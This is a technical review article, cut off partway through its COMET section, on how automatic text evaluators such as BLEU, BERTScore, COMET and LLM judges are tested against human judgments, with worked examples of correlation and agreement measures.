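# Checking Automatic Text Evaluators Against Human Judgment: BERTScore, COMET, G-Eval, LLMBar and Later Tests of LLM Judges

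## Automatic evaluators and how their agreement with people is measured

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores or compares generated texts in place of a person. Developers use them on machine translations, summaries, image captions and chatbot answers, mainly because human evaluation is slow and costly and developers need to score a system repeatedly while building it. Some evaluators are *metrics*, which return a number for a text, usually by a formula or a small trained model. Others are *LLM judges*, large language models (LLMs) prompted to rate a text or pick the better of two. Both kinds make mistakes, so researchers test them, usually by comparing their results with human judgments of the same texts. Researchers call this testing *meta-evaluation*.

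Generated text is hard to score because it has no answer key. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in translation, where the set of correct answers to each input is large and usually unknown. The traditional solution is a program that measures how close the output is to a *reference*, a text that a person has written for the same input.

### Word overlap and its limits

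BLEU, for many years the standard metric in machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart in summarisation, count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU divides the number of matches by the number of n-grams in the output. It usually takes the geometric mean of the results for runs of one to four words, then lowers the score of very short outputs, which could otherwise score well by including only words likely to match. ROUGE-n divides by the number of n-grams in the reference instead, so a summary scores higher when it covers more of what the reference covers.

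*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) shows how counting matching n-grams can favor the wrong output. For the reference "people like foreign cars", the output "consumers prefer imported cars" has the same meaning but shares only one of its four words. BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which means something else but shares two of its five words and the pair "people like". BLEU is also insensitive to some changes in word order. If a translation turns *A because B* into *B because A*, and A and B are long clauses, nearly all the short n-grams still match and the score barely changes.

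BLEU nevertheless did well in many tests. Zhang and colleagues report that, for translation systems from 2018, BLEU's average score per system correlates above 0.94 with the average human score in six of seven language pairs. Averaging over a whole test set hides many mistakes on single sentences, and each language pair had only 5 to 16 systems to rank.

Researchers nonetheless grew more critical of word-overlap metrics. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly contests for translation systems and for metrics, and *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) was subtitled "Stop Using BLEU". Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, consider BLEU and ROUGE useful for surface-level assessment but say they often correlate weakly with human judgment on complex or creative tasks. The question is less settled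 than the WMT22 subtitle suggests, because chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, came near the top on single texts when Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 evaluators on longer and harder translations in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

### Kinds of evaluator

Automatic evaluators differ in what they take as input, whether they were trained on human ratings, and the form of their output. The model inside an evaluator is its *backend*. BERTScore and COMET use an encoder, which turns text into vectors, while an LLM judge uses a full language model.

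| Evaluator | How it works | Needs a reference | Trained on human ratings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | counts shared words or characters | yes | no | score |
| BERTScore | compares word vectors from an encoder | yes | no | score |
| COMET-22 | encoder fine-tuned to predict ratings | yes | yes | score |
| CometKiwi | like COMET, but without the reference | no | yes | score |
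| G-Eval | prompted language model | no | no | score |
| GPT-4 as judge in MT-Bench | prompted language model | mostly no | no | better of two |

A reference gives the evaluator a fixed text to compare the output with, but someone has to write it, and it is only one of many good wordings. Reference-free evaluators, which translation researchers call quality estimation systems, use only the source and the output, so they can score the output of systems in live use, where no reference exists.

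Training on human ratings lets a metric learn which differences people care about. Zhang and colleagues object that the ratings are expensive and that a metric trained on one domain may generalise poorly to another, even within the same language and task. An LLM judge avoids the expense of training ratings because its user can write the criteria into the prompt, but the user then depends on how the underlying model interprets them.

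An evaluator can either score one text or compare two. Scores can be averaged and tracked over time. Comparison spares the evaluator from deciding what a 4 out of 5 means, but it takes more work, since ten systems make 45 pairs. It also adds a complication, because one of the two answers must come first in the prompt.

### The human labels

Meta-evaluation requires *gold labels*, the judgments that researchers treat as correct. The simplest are ratings on a scale. SummEval, a widely used collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, has ratings from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Translation researchers have used a scale from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar).

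Direct Assessment, which WMT adopted as its official method in 2017, uses a continuous scale from 0 to 100 instead of discrete steps. Raters differ in severity, so the organisers also compute a z-score by subtracting the rater's mean from each rating and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. A 60 from a harsh rater can then count as much as an 80 from a lenient one.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores a translation by its errors rather than by a rater's overall impression. A professional translator marks each error, gives it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades its severity. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues set out in 2021, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error adds 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse adds 25. Lower scores are better. A sentence with a major mistranslation, a minor error in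 phrasing and a minor punctuation error scores 6.1. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable system rankings against the power to tell systems apart.

MQM became the usual gold standard for translation metrics because it overturned earlier results. Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-evaluate the 2020 WMT outputs with MQM, and the new ranking of Chinese–English systems correlated negatively with the old one. MQM ranked one professional human translation second of ten, whereas crowdworkers had ranked it last of nine. The crowdworkers had compared each output with a reference translation rather than the Chinese source.

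MQM's drawback is its cost, which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, estimate can be up to about ten times that of a plain rating. Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), drops the error categories. The annotator marks each faulty stretch of text as minor or major and then, with the marks in view, scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. On 13 translations of the same English texts into German, ESA put 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM scores did. A new round of MQM with other professionals matched the same share of pairs, even though they marked about a sixth as many errors as the original annotators (0.53 per segment, meaning a sentence or paragraph, against 3.37).

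Annotators usually label chatbot answers with preferences. They see two outputs and choose the better one or call a tie. Researchers can also derive preferences from error marks. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), three annotators assess each pair of translations, and the analysis reduces each annotator's assessment to a > b, a = b or a < b.

### Measures of agreement

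A measure of agreement turns many pairs of scores into one number. Each pair is a human score and an evaluator's score for the same text, and the texts come from several systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) says this number should be easy to interpret, separate better evaluators from worse ones, and rank them stably.

**Pearson's correlation** asks how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores. With human scores $x_i$, evaluator scores $y_i$ and their means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

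$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1. Because it uses the size of each difference, one extreme case can dominate it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that such outliers often led to false confidence in translation metrics. In an invented example, people give five systems average scores of 70, 72, 74, 76 and 20, and a metric gives them 76, 74, 72, 70 and 20. The metric ranks the first four systems in reverse order, but Pearson's r is still 0.98 because both sets of scores place the fifth system far below the others.

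**Spearman's correlation** applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores. With n items, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item i, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On the five systems above it is exactly 0.

**Kendall's tau** looks at pairs. A pair is concordant if people and the evaluator put its two members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

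$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If people rank four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 from worst to best, and a metric scores them 0.80, 0.78, 0.90 and 0.95, the metric orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses the first two outputs. Kendall's tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient for the same data is 0.80, and Pearson's is 0.91. A "correlation of 0.8" is therefore hard to interpret unless the coefficient is named.

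**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in the right order, here 5/6 or 0.83. Without ties, tau is just twice the accuracy minus one, but accuracy is easier to explain because guessing gives 0.5. Researchers mostly apply it to pairs of systems. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), Tom Kocmi and others introduced it in 2021 to address the outlier problem. On the five invented systems it gives only 0.4. WMT has since moved to soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how certain each difference is, and, for single texts, to pairwise accuracy with calibrated ties.

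Tied scores are a problem for rank correlations. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that a scale from 1 to 5 was never meant to rank a hundred items. Many items must share a score, so the value of a rank correlation depends partly on how its formula treats ties. Variants such as Kendall's tau-b adjust for ties, but researchers still disagree about how well they work when there are many.

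**Cohen's kappa** suits labels without an order, such as "A is better" and "B is better". It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, write it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two raters who choose at random but keep their own overall proportions of each label. Take 85% observed agreement. If both raters use two labels equally often, chance gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. If both choose the same label 90% of the time, chance gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.03/0.18, about 0.17. In the second case the evaluator has done little more than learn which answer is common. The difference matters in practice: on one popular benchmark, Norman and colleagues found kappa at least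 33 percentage points below raw agreement for every one of 21 judges.

Krippendorff's alpha extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters and to rating scales, where ratings of 1 and 2 disagree less than ratings of 1 and 4. Elangovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to using either coefficient on machines, which is that both were designed to check the reliability of interchangeable human raters and so correct for random slips. A model's errors tend to be systematic, and correcting for chance does not expose them.

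### Single texts and whole systems

Researchers can measure agreement on single texts, the *segment level*, or on the average quality of whole systems, the *system level*. Agreement at the two levels can be completely different. In the invented table below, systems A, B and C translate the same three texts.

| | Human A | Human B | Human C | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
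| Text 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 95 | 65 | 35 |
| Text 2 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Text 3 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Average | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 60 |

The evaluator's average scores put the systems in the right order, so its pairwise accuracy over systems is perfect. On individual texts, it orders three pairs correctly, all on text 1, and reverses the other six. The averages are still in the right order because the wide score gaps on text 1 outweigh the narrower reversed gaps on texts 2 and 3.

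The three-text example is contrived, but something similar routinely happens with hundreds of texts. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so if an evaluator's errors are independent from text to text and typically 20 points in size, its average over 400 texts will typically be off by about one point. Averaging does not reduce errors that always favour the same system.

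An evaluator can be much better at ranking systems than at ranking individual translations, or the reverse. In the 2025 WMT contest, Lavie and colleagues placed GPT-4.1, used as an LLM judge, in the top group for ranking systems but only in the eighteenth for ranking translations of the same text. They placed chrF in the fourth group for systems and the second for translations of the same text. Human ratings also agree less on single segments than on systems. When Freitag, Foster and colleagues compared two sets of labels from professional translators, one from the 0–6 scale and one from MQM, the system rankings mostly agreed, but Kendall's tau on single segments was only about 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means the two sets ordered about three pairs in four the same way. An evaluator that ranks systems well may therefore be useful for choosing between two translation engines but still be poor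 at filtering out individual bad translations.

### What disagreement between people does to the comparison

People often disagree about generated text, so their labels are partly noise and an evaluator cannot agree with them perfectly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites agreement between people of 81% on pairs of answers in the MT-Bench benchmark and 66% on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. It also cites kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 for subjective ratings of generated text.

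For Pearson's correlation there is a formula for the limit, which *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives. Suppose an evaluator knew the true quality of every text. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance of true quality, $\sigma_e^2$ the average variance of one person's rating around it, and n the number of ratings behind each gold label. The correlation would still be only

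$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}$$

If individual ratings vary as much around a text's true quality as true quality varies between texts, an evaluator's correlation with the ratings can reach at most 0.71 with one rater per text and 0.89 with the average of four. True quality can't be observed, so researchers estimate this cap from how consistent the ratings are. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates it for data where some items' ratings are noisier than others', and shows that the square of the cap estimates the correlation between a set of ratings and a repeat of it.

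A high cap means only that the raters are consistent, as a comparison on SummEval shows. Two separate panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, rated the same summaries there. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored all 1,600 summaries with one LLM judge, a version of the open model Qwen2.5. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on which quality was rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

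The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent with one another, so carelessness does not fit as an explanation. Any one crowdworker predicted the average of the others at about 0.62, and the caps for coherence were 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowd. The expert panel predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd's scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so despite their consistency they were useless for comparing systems. Narayanan does not establish why. Training is not the only difference between the panels, because only the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores. The result comes from one dataset and one family of models, but it is enough to show that "correlates 0.55 with humans" is incomplete without specifying which humans.

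Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement among themselves can also mislead when a study pools items that people agree on with items they dispute. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet decide whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset with five human labels per item. Across all items, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the model's majority label and the human majority. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, alpha between the model and the human majority was 0.83, compared with 1.00 among the people. On the most disputed 16%, it was 0.37, compared with 0.04 among the people.

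He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that splitting the data by whether people agreed also needs care. The judge is compared with a majority or median label, in which individual quirks have largely cancelled out, while each person is compared with other individuals, whose quirks remain. Selecting the items on which these people disagreed also guarantees that their agreement there will be low, just as selecting the unanimous items guarantees that it will be perfect.

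They propose holding out one person at a time and scoring that person against the median of the rest, just as the judge is scored. They tested this on three software benchmarks, which cover summaries of code, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. In each, the judge that the original study had rated best scored below the held-out human overall. As a control, they also put a person in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage over the panel that GPT-4-turbo had shown when rating content, so the advantage there is not evidence of better judgment. Nearly half the descriptions of code changes were also disputed, with ratings at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

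The best translation metrics can now agree with a set of human labels more closely than other human labels do. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) used one set of MQM labels as the gold standard and scored other sets of human labels against it alongside the metrics. On English–Spanish translations from 2024, human ESA scores had a soft pairwise accuracy of 80%, while the best metric reached 86%. Other human MQM labels, made with the same method as the gold standard, consistently took the top places only in the 2020 data.

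Proietti and colleagues decline to call this human parity. Some of the test sets were small, and some of the annotation may have been poor. A metric that measures only fluency tied with the human ESA scores at ranking systems, which suggests that the texts were too easy to translate to reveal much difference between systems. A metric can also outrank a person by matching the habits of the raters who made the gold labels. They mention one metric whose developers optimised it to do this and obtained exceptionally high agreement. To keep progress measurable, they propose harder test sets and several annotations for each translation.

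## BERTScore: comparing texts by their word embeddings

BERTScore replaces BLEU's exact matches with degrees of similarity, so "imported" can get most of the credit for matching "foreign". Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a simple metric that would work across tasks and languages without training on human ratings.

### How the score works

BERTScore uses an encoder such as BERT, a neural network trained to predict hidden words in large amounts of text. The encoder splits the reference and the output into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each. These vectors are *contextual embeddings*, meaning they depend on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" has a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

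BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between each token's vector in the reference and each token's vector in the output. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each token, BERTScore keeps only the highest similarity with any token in the other text. This is called *greedy matching*, and it allows two tokens to match the same token in the other text.

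Let $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_m$ be the vectors of the m reference tokens and $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_n$ those of the n output tokens, all scaled to length 1 so that the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,(\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,(\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

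Recall (R) measures how much of the reference the output covers, and precision (P) measures how much of the output the reference supports. F1 combines them and lies closer to the lower one.

Suppose the reference is "prices rose sharply" and the output is "costs increased yesterday", with these invented similarities:

| | costs | increased | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **prices** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
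| **rose** | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| **sharply** | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Recall is the average of the highest value in each row, (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.65)/3 = 0.80. Precision is the average of the highest value in each column, (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.50)/3 = 0.75. F1 is 0.774. "Increased" is the best match for both "rose" and "sharply". "Yesterday" scores 0.50 although nothing in the reference supports it.

These averages give "the" as much weight as "sharply". An optional weighting by inverse document frequency (idf) gives rare tokens more influence. For a token w and M reference sentences,

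$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}$$

If "prices" and "rose" each occur in one reference in 50, and "sharply" in one in 2,500, "sharply" has twice the weight of either. Recall falls to (0.90 + 0.85 + 2 × 0.65)/4, or 0.76. Zhang and colleagues found that the weights only sometimes helped in translation, and then only a little.

The last step, also optional, rescales the scores to make them easier to read. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but actual BERTScores cluster near the top of that range. For each language and encoder, Zhang and colleagues scored a million random pairs of unrelated sentences from the web and used the average as a baseline, b. The rescaled score is (score − b)/(1 − b). With a baseline of 0.70, the 0.774 in the example becomes 0.25. Rescaling doesn't change rankings, but it does change the values, so readers can judge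 little about quality from a BERTScore of 0.85 unless they know the encoder and the scaling.

MoverScore, a similar metric from the same year, matches all the tokens jointly to get the smallest total distance, instead of matching each token separately to the most similar one in the other text. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same embeddings, joint matching did not consistently improve results. BERTScore is fast enough to run during training. On one graphics card, it scored 2,998 translations in 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU.

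### Choosing the encoder and its layer

BERTScore requires choosing both an encoder and a layer, because each layer of an encoder produces its own set of vectors. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders. They chose the layers using human ratings of single translations from an earlier WMT contest, WMT16, because choosing them on the main test would have inflated its results. For the Chinese encoder, they used WMT17 data because WMT16 had no English–Chinese translations.

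Scores computed from a model's middle layers usually agreed best with human judgments, and agreement fell clearly in the final layers. The best layer was the 9th of 12 in the base version of BERT, the 17th of 24 in the large version of RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT), and the 7th of 24 in the large version of XLNet. BERTScore recommends RoBERTa-large for English and suggests a multilingual BERT for most other languages, but warns that the multilingual model's results are less stable for languages with little training text.

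BERTScore therefore does depend on human ratings to a small extent. The ratings trained nothing, but they decided which layer to read.

### The 2019 tests

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems. The main test was WMT18, with 149 translation systems and 14 language pairs, counting each direction separately. Another 202 systems came from WMT16 and WMT17, and 12 came from an image-captioning contest. The WMT18 results are independent evidence, but the WMT16 results are not, because the WMT16 ratings were also used to choose the layer.

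BERTScore's clearest improvement on WMT18 was in scoring single translations. Its F1 had a higher Kendall's tau than BLEU in all 14 directions, for instance 0.550 against 0.415 from German to English. F1 also beat RUSE, a metric trained on earlier human ratings, in all seven directions into English. Still, its tau from Chinese to English was only 0.264, which means it ordered about 63% of pairs of translations correctly, ignoring ties.

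Another test imitated a developer choosing the best of many versions of a system. For each language pair, the researchers built 10,000 artificial systems by taking each sentence's translation from a randomly chosen real system. They drew 100 of these hybrids, checked whether the one the metric scored highest also had the highest human score, and repeated the draw 100,000 times. Random guessing would pick the best hybrid 1% of the time. F1 picked it in 82% of draws from German to English, 14% from Turkish to English and 3% from English to Turkish. It beat BLEU in 13 of the 14 directions, often narrowly. Random mixing probably makes the hybrids very similar in quality, so a wrong choice may have been only slightly worse than the best one.

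BERTScore's results were less reassuring for image captioning, where agreement with human judgment depended heavily on which score was used. Across the 12 systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. The correlation was −0.105 for precision and 0.322 for F1, which the researchers recommend for translation. Adding idf weights raised the correlation for recall to 0.917, close to the 0.939 of a trained metric that also used the images.

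PAWS, a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, tests whether a metric detects changes in word order. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share every word but mean different things. Metrics are rated by the probability that they score a true paraphrase higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore's F1 fell from 0.761 on ordinary question pairs to 0.685 on 667 PAWS pairs, while BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527. These results suggest that contextual embeddings carry some information about word order, but F1 would still score the false paraphrase higher almost a third of the time.

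### A correlation from five systems

The WMT18 results for Turkish to English show how little a system-level correlation can mean when there are few systems. Only five systems took part. Zhang and colleagues report these Pearson correlations with human scores, for the five real systems and for the 10,000 hybrids made from their translations:

| Version of BERTScore | Five real systems | 10,000 hybrids |
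|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.791 | 0.846 |
| Recall | 0.054 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.499 | 0.760 |
| F1 with idf weights | 0.826 | 0.453 |

Precision looks excellent and recall useless on the real systems, but the two were almost equal on single translations in the same language pair, with a tau of 0.280 for precision and 0.290 for recall over about 9,000 comparisons. Idf weighting appears to greatly improve F1's performance on the real systems but worsen it on the hybrids.

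Five systems are too few to settle such questions. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for precision's correlation of 0.791 runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. The hybrid systems reduce some of the noise, but they recombine translations from the same five systems, so they provide little evidence of how well the metric would score a sixth.

### Small penalties for serious errors

The original paper shows some of BERTScore's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compared how people and BERTScore ranked 560 German–English translations, from most to least similar to their references. One translation gave poor knowledge of English as the cause of unemployment, where the reference had German. People ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Encoders give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, as names of languages do. BERTScore also failed to recognise a correct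 unit conversion. It ranked a translation that had "1,80 metres" for "5ft 11in" 551st, while people ranked it 124th.

Later researchers studied such errors with corruption tests, in which they damage a text in a known way and check whether its score falls. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) made 35 kinds of change to English translations from ten languages, producing about 31,000 examples. BERTScore gave a lower score to 98.1% of the damaged translations, compared with 78.7% for BLEU. BERTScore's rate was 99.6% when a negation was added or removed, 99.1% for a wrong name and 98.9% for a wrong number.

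Judging by those figures, BERTScore seems to detect changes to negation and numbers, but the size of the drop in score matters too. Karpinska and colleagues expressed each drop as a fraction of the drop caused by deleting the whole translation. The fraction was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.067 for a wrong gender, but 0.33 for putting the sentence in lower case. A small drop is enough to reveal an error when two texts are otherwise identical. In real comparisons the texts also differ in wording, and those differences can easily affect the score more than the error does.

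Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested BERTScore on German sentences that each had two correct English translations and at least one bad one. They used one correct translation as the reference and checked whether BERTScore rated the other above the bad ones. It did in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. Accuracy was 100% for ambiguous words, where a mistake usually produces an obviously wrong word, but 42.9% for function words. For example, if the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", then "You're crazy, right?" is correct and "You're crazy, are not you?" is wrong, though the wrong one looks more like the reference. The test set was small, so the figures for single categories are rough.

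A second experiment varied how closely the reference resembled the faulty translation. Each machine translation with errors came with an independent human translation and a corrected version of itself. When the independent translation was the reference, Hanna and Bojar found that BERTScore preferred the correct text to the faulty one in at least 97% of cases for every type of error. When the corrected version was the reference, the faulty original shared most of the reference's wording, and accuracy fell to between 44% and 50% for every type except untranslated words, where it was 73%. They suggest that BERTScore is better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing similar systems or several outputs of one system.

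### Numbers and negation

BERTScore can give high scores to financial sentences whose numbers differ widely. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a score of 0.97 between sentences announcing a 2% and a 20% rise in revenue. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.976 against "Revenue increased by 40%", higher than the 0.964 between 3.56% and 4%. The researchers suggest this happens because the encoder breaks numbers into pieces, so "3.56" has no single vector for its value, and because greedy matching pairs "4" with "40", which look alike.

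They then altered numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, news and social media. The metric correctly picked which of two altered versions was numerically closer to the original 92% of the time for random changes and 83% for changes made by rules, such as shifting a date or adding a decimal. Accuracy fell to 67% and 48% when the changes were in two unrelated sentences. The 48% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the order counted as correct depends on the raw difference between the numbers. This makes changing $1,000 to $1,010 a bigger alteration than changing $2 to $9, and few readers would agree. An encoder with extra training on financial text did no better, which suggests that choosing an encoder from the right field does not solve the problem.

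The most striking evidence that BERTScore can miss negation comes from medicine. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked seven models or model variants to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the underlying studies. In one condition, they first reversed the factual claims in every abstract, and the models wrote false conclusions. Scored against the published conclusions, Gemini Flash 2.5's averaged 0.845 with the reversed abstracts and 0.855 with the true ones. For the other six, the false conclusions scored as high as those based on the true abstracts, or slightly higher.

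A panel of three LLM judges gave Gemini's conclusions 3.16 out of 5 with the true abstracts and 1.01 with the reversed ones. Ha and colleagues had checked the panel against people with medical backgrounds, though not on the reversed material, and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.81. The contrast with *DEMETR* makes sense because *DEMETR* compared a negated sentence with an otherwise identical one, while here every conclusion had its own wording, and that variation hid the reversal from BERTScore.

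*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that negation lowered BERTScore considerably in Tamil and Telugu but much less in the other Indian languages it covered.

One remedy is to train a metric on negated sentences. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) did this with BLEURT, an encoder-based metric that learns from human ratings. On the *DEMETR* scale, the negation-trained version dropped by 0.93 for a negation, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20. For shuffled words, it dropped by only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for BLEURT-20. The new training may not be the reason, since the two metrics use encoders of very different sizes, but a user who cares about word order would be better off with BLEURT-20.

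### Social bias

Encoders also learn stereotypes from their training text, and BERTScore can pass these on to the systems developers use it to choose. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tests this with pairs of outputs that differ only in a word for a social group. In one reference, a carpenter makes a desk for a clerk "because the clerk needed a desk". The outputs replace "the clerk" in that clause with "she" or "he". Nothing indicates the clerk's gender, so the scores should be equal. With scores rescaled so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 100, the output with "she" scored 70 and the one with "he" scored 39.

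Over 396 such pairs, the average gap was 6.99 points for BERTScore with its default encoder, against 0.10 to 1.23 for five metrics based on word or character overlap. Overlap metrics score the two outputs almost equally because neither pronoun appears in the reference, so both count as mismatches. The 6.99 average ignores direction, so it includes cases where BERTScore favoured the output that broke the stereotype. When gaps in those cases count as negative, the average is still 4.43 points in favour of stereotypes. The study also found gaps for race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status.

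Replacing the BERT-large encoder with a version trained on text with many of its gendered words swapped reduced the gender gap from 4.39 to 2.09. The average correlation with human scores for translation systems fell only from 0.796 to 0.794.

### Where researchers still use it

BERTScore remains common despite these results. The literature review *Text Generation* (2024) found it in 13 papers, more than any other metric that relies on a trained model. Huang and colleagues cite several financial benchmarks that use it, and WMT included it in its 2025 test of evaluators. In translation, it had lost its lead by 2021, when a large comparison cited by Hanna and Bojar ranked it in the middle, ahead of BLEU, and recommended COMET instead. On summaries, its agreement with human ratings is low, and *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues,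 2022) found that it handles summaries with missing endings badly.

Recent benchmarks tend to report BERTScore beside an LLM judge's scores, and the two can differ widely. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) used both to score answers to open-ended questions from Greek examinations. BERTScore gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer that the judge scored 0. Every model's average BERTScore was between 64% and 71%, while the judge's averages ranged from 31% or lower to 84% or higher. Judged by BERTScore alone, the models would seem about equally good.

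Length explains some of the disagreement. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses BERTScore as one of four metrics and found a correlation of −0.37 between the score and the length of an output relative to its reference. Extra content lowers precision even when it is accurate. Mistral Large 3 ranked first overall and on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore. The factual correctness measure, which has an LLM judge reduce each text to a list of claims, showed almost no correlation with length. The lower BERTScores for long outputs may still be justified, because a summary can contain all the right claims and still be too long.

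## COMET: a translation metric trained on human ratings

BERTScore converts word similarities into a score by a fixed formula. COMET (Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Evaluation of Translation) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations. It also uses the source text, which BERTScore does not use. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) presented COMET as a framework for building metrics, so the name covers several models trained on different kinds of rating to predict different things.

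### From three texts to one score

COMET takes a source sentence, a machine translation and a reference translation as input. XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained on text in many languages, converts each of the three separately into vectors. Because the same encoder handles both languages, COMET can compare the translation's vectors with those of the source as well as the reference.

Zhang and colleagues chose a single encoder layer for BERTScore. COMET instead learns how much weight to give each layer. If $\mathbf{e}_j^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token j at layer ℓ, the combined vector is

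$$\mathbf{e}_j = \mu \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, \mathbf{e}_j^{(\ell)}$$

where the weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and sum to 1, and μ is a learned scaling factor. During training, COMET randomly ignores some layers so that it doesn't come to depend on one. It then averages the token vectors of each text, which gives one vector for the source (**s**), one for the translation (**h**, for "hypothesis") and one for the reference (**r**).

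The next step joins six vectors end to end:

$$\mathbf{x} = [\mathbf{h};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}|]$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Suppose the first two entries of **h** are 0.6 and −0.2, and those of **r** are 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.30 and −0.08, and the absolute differences are 0.1 and 0.6, so both operations show that the texts differ more in the second entry. Rei and colleagues left **s** itself out of **x** because adding it improved Kendall's tau in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those 8.

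A small network called a regressor turns **x** into a score $\hat y$. Training adjusts the regressor, and after the first pass through the data also the encoder, to minimise the mean squared error against the human scores y:

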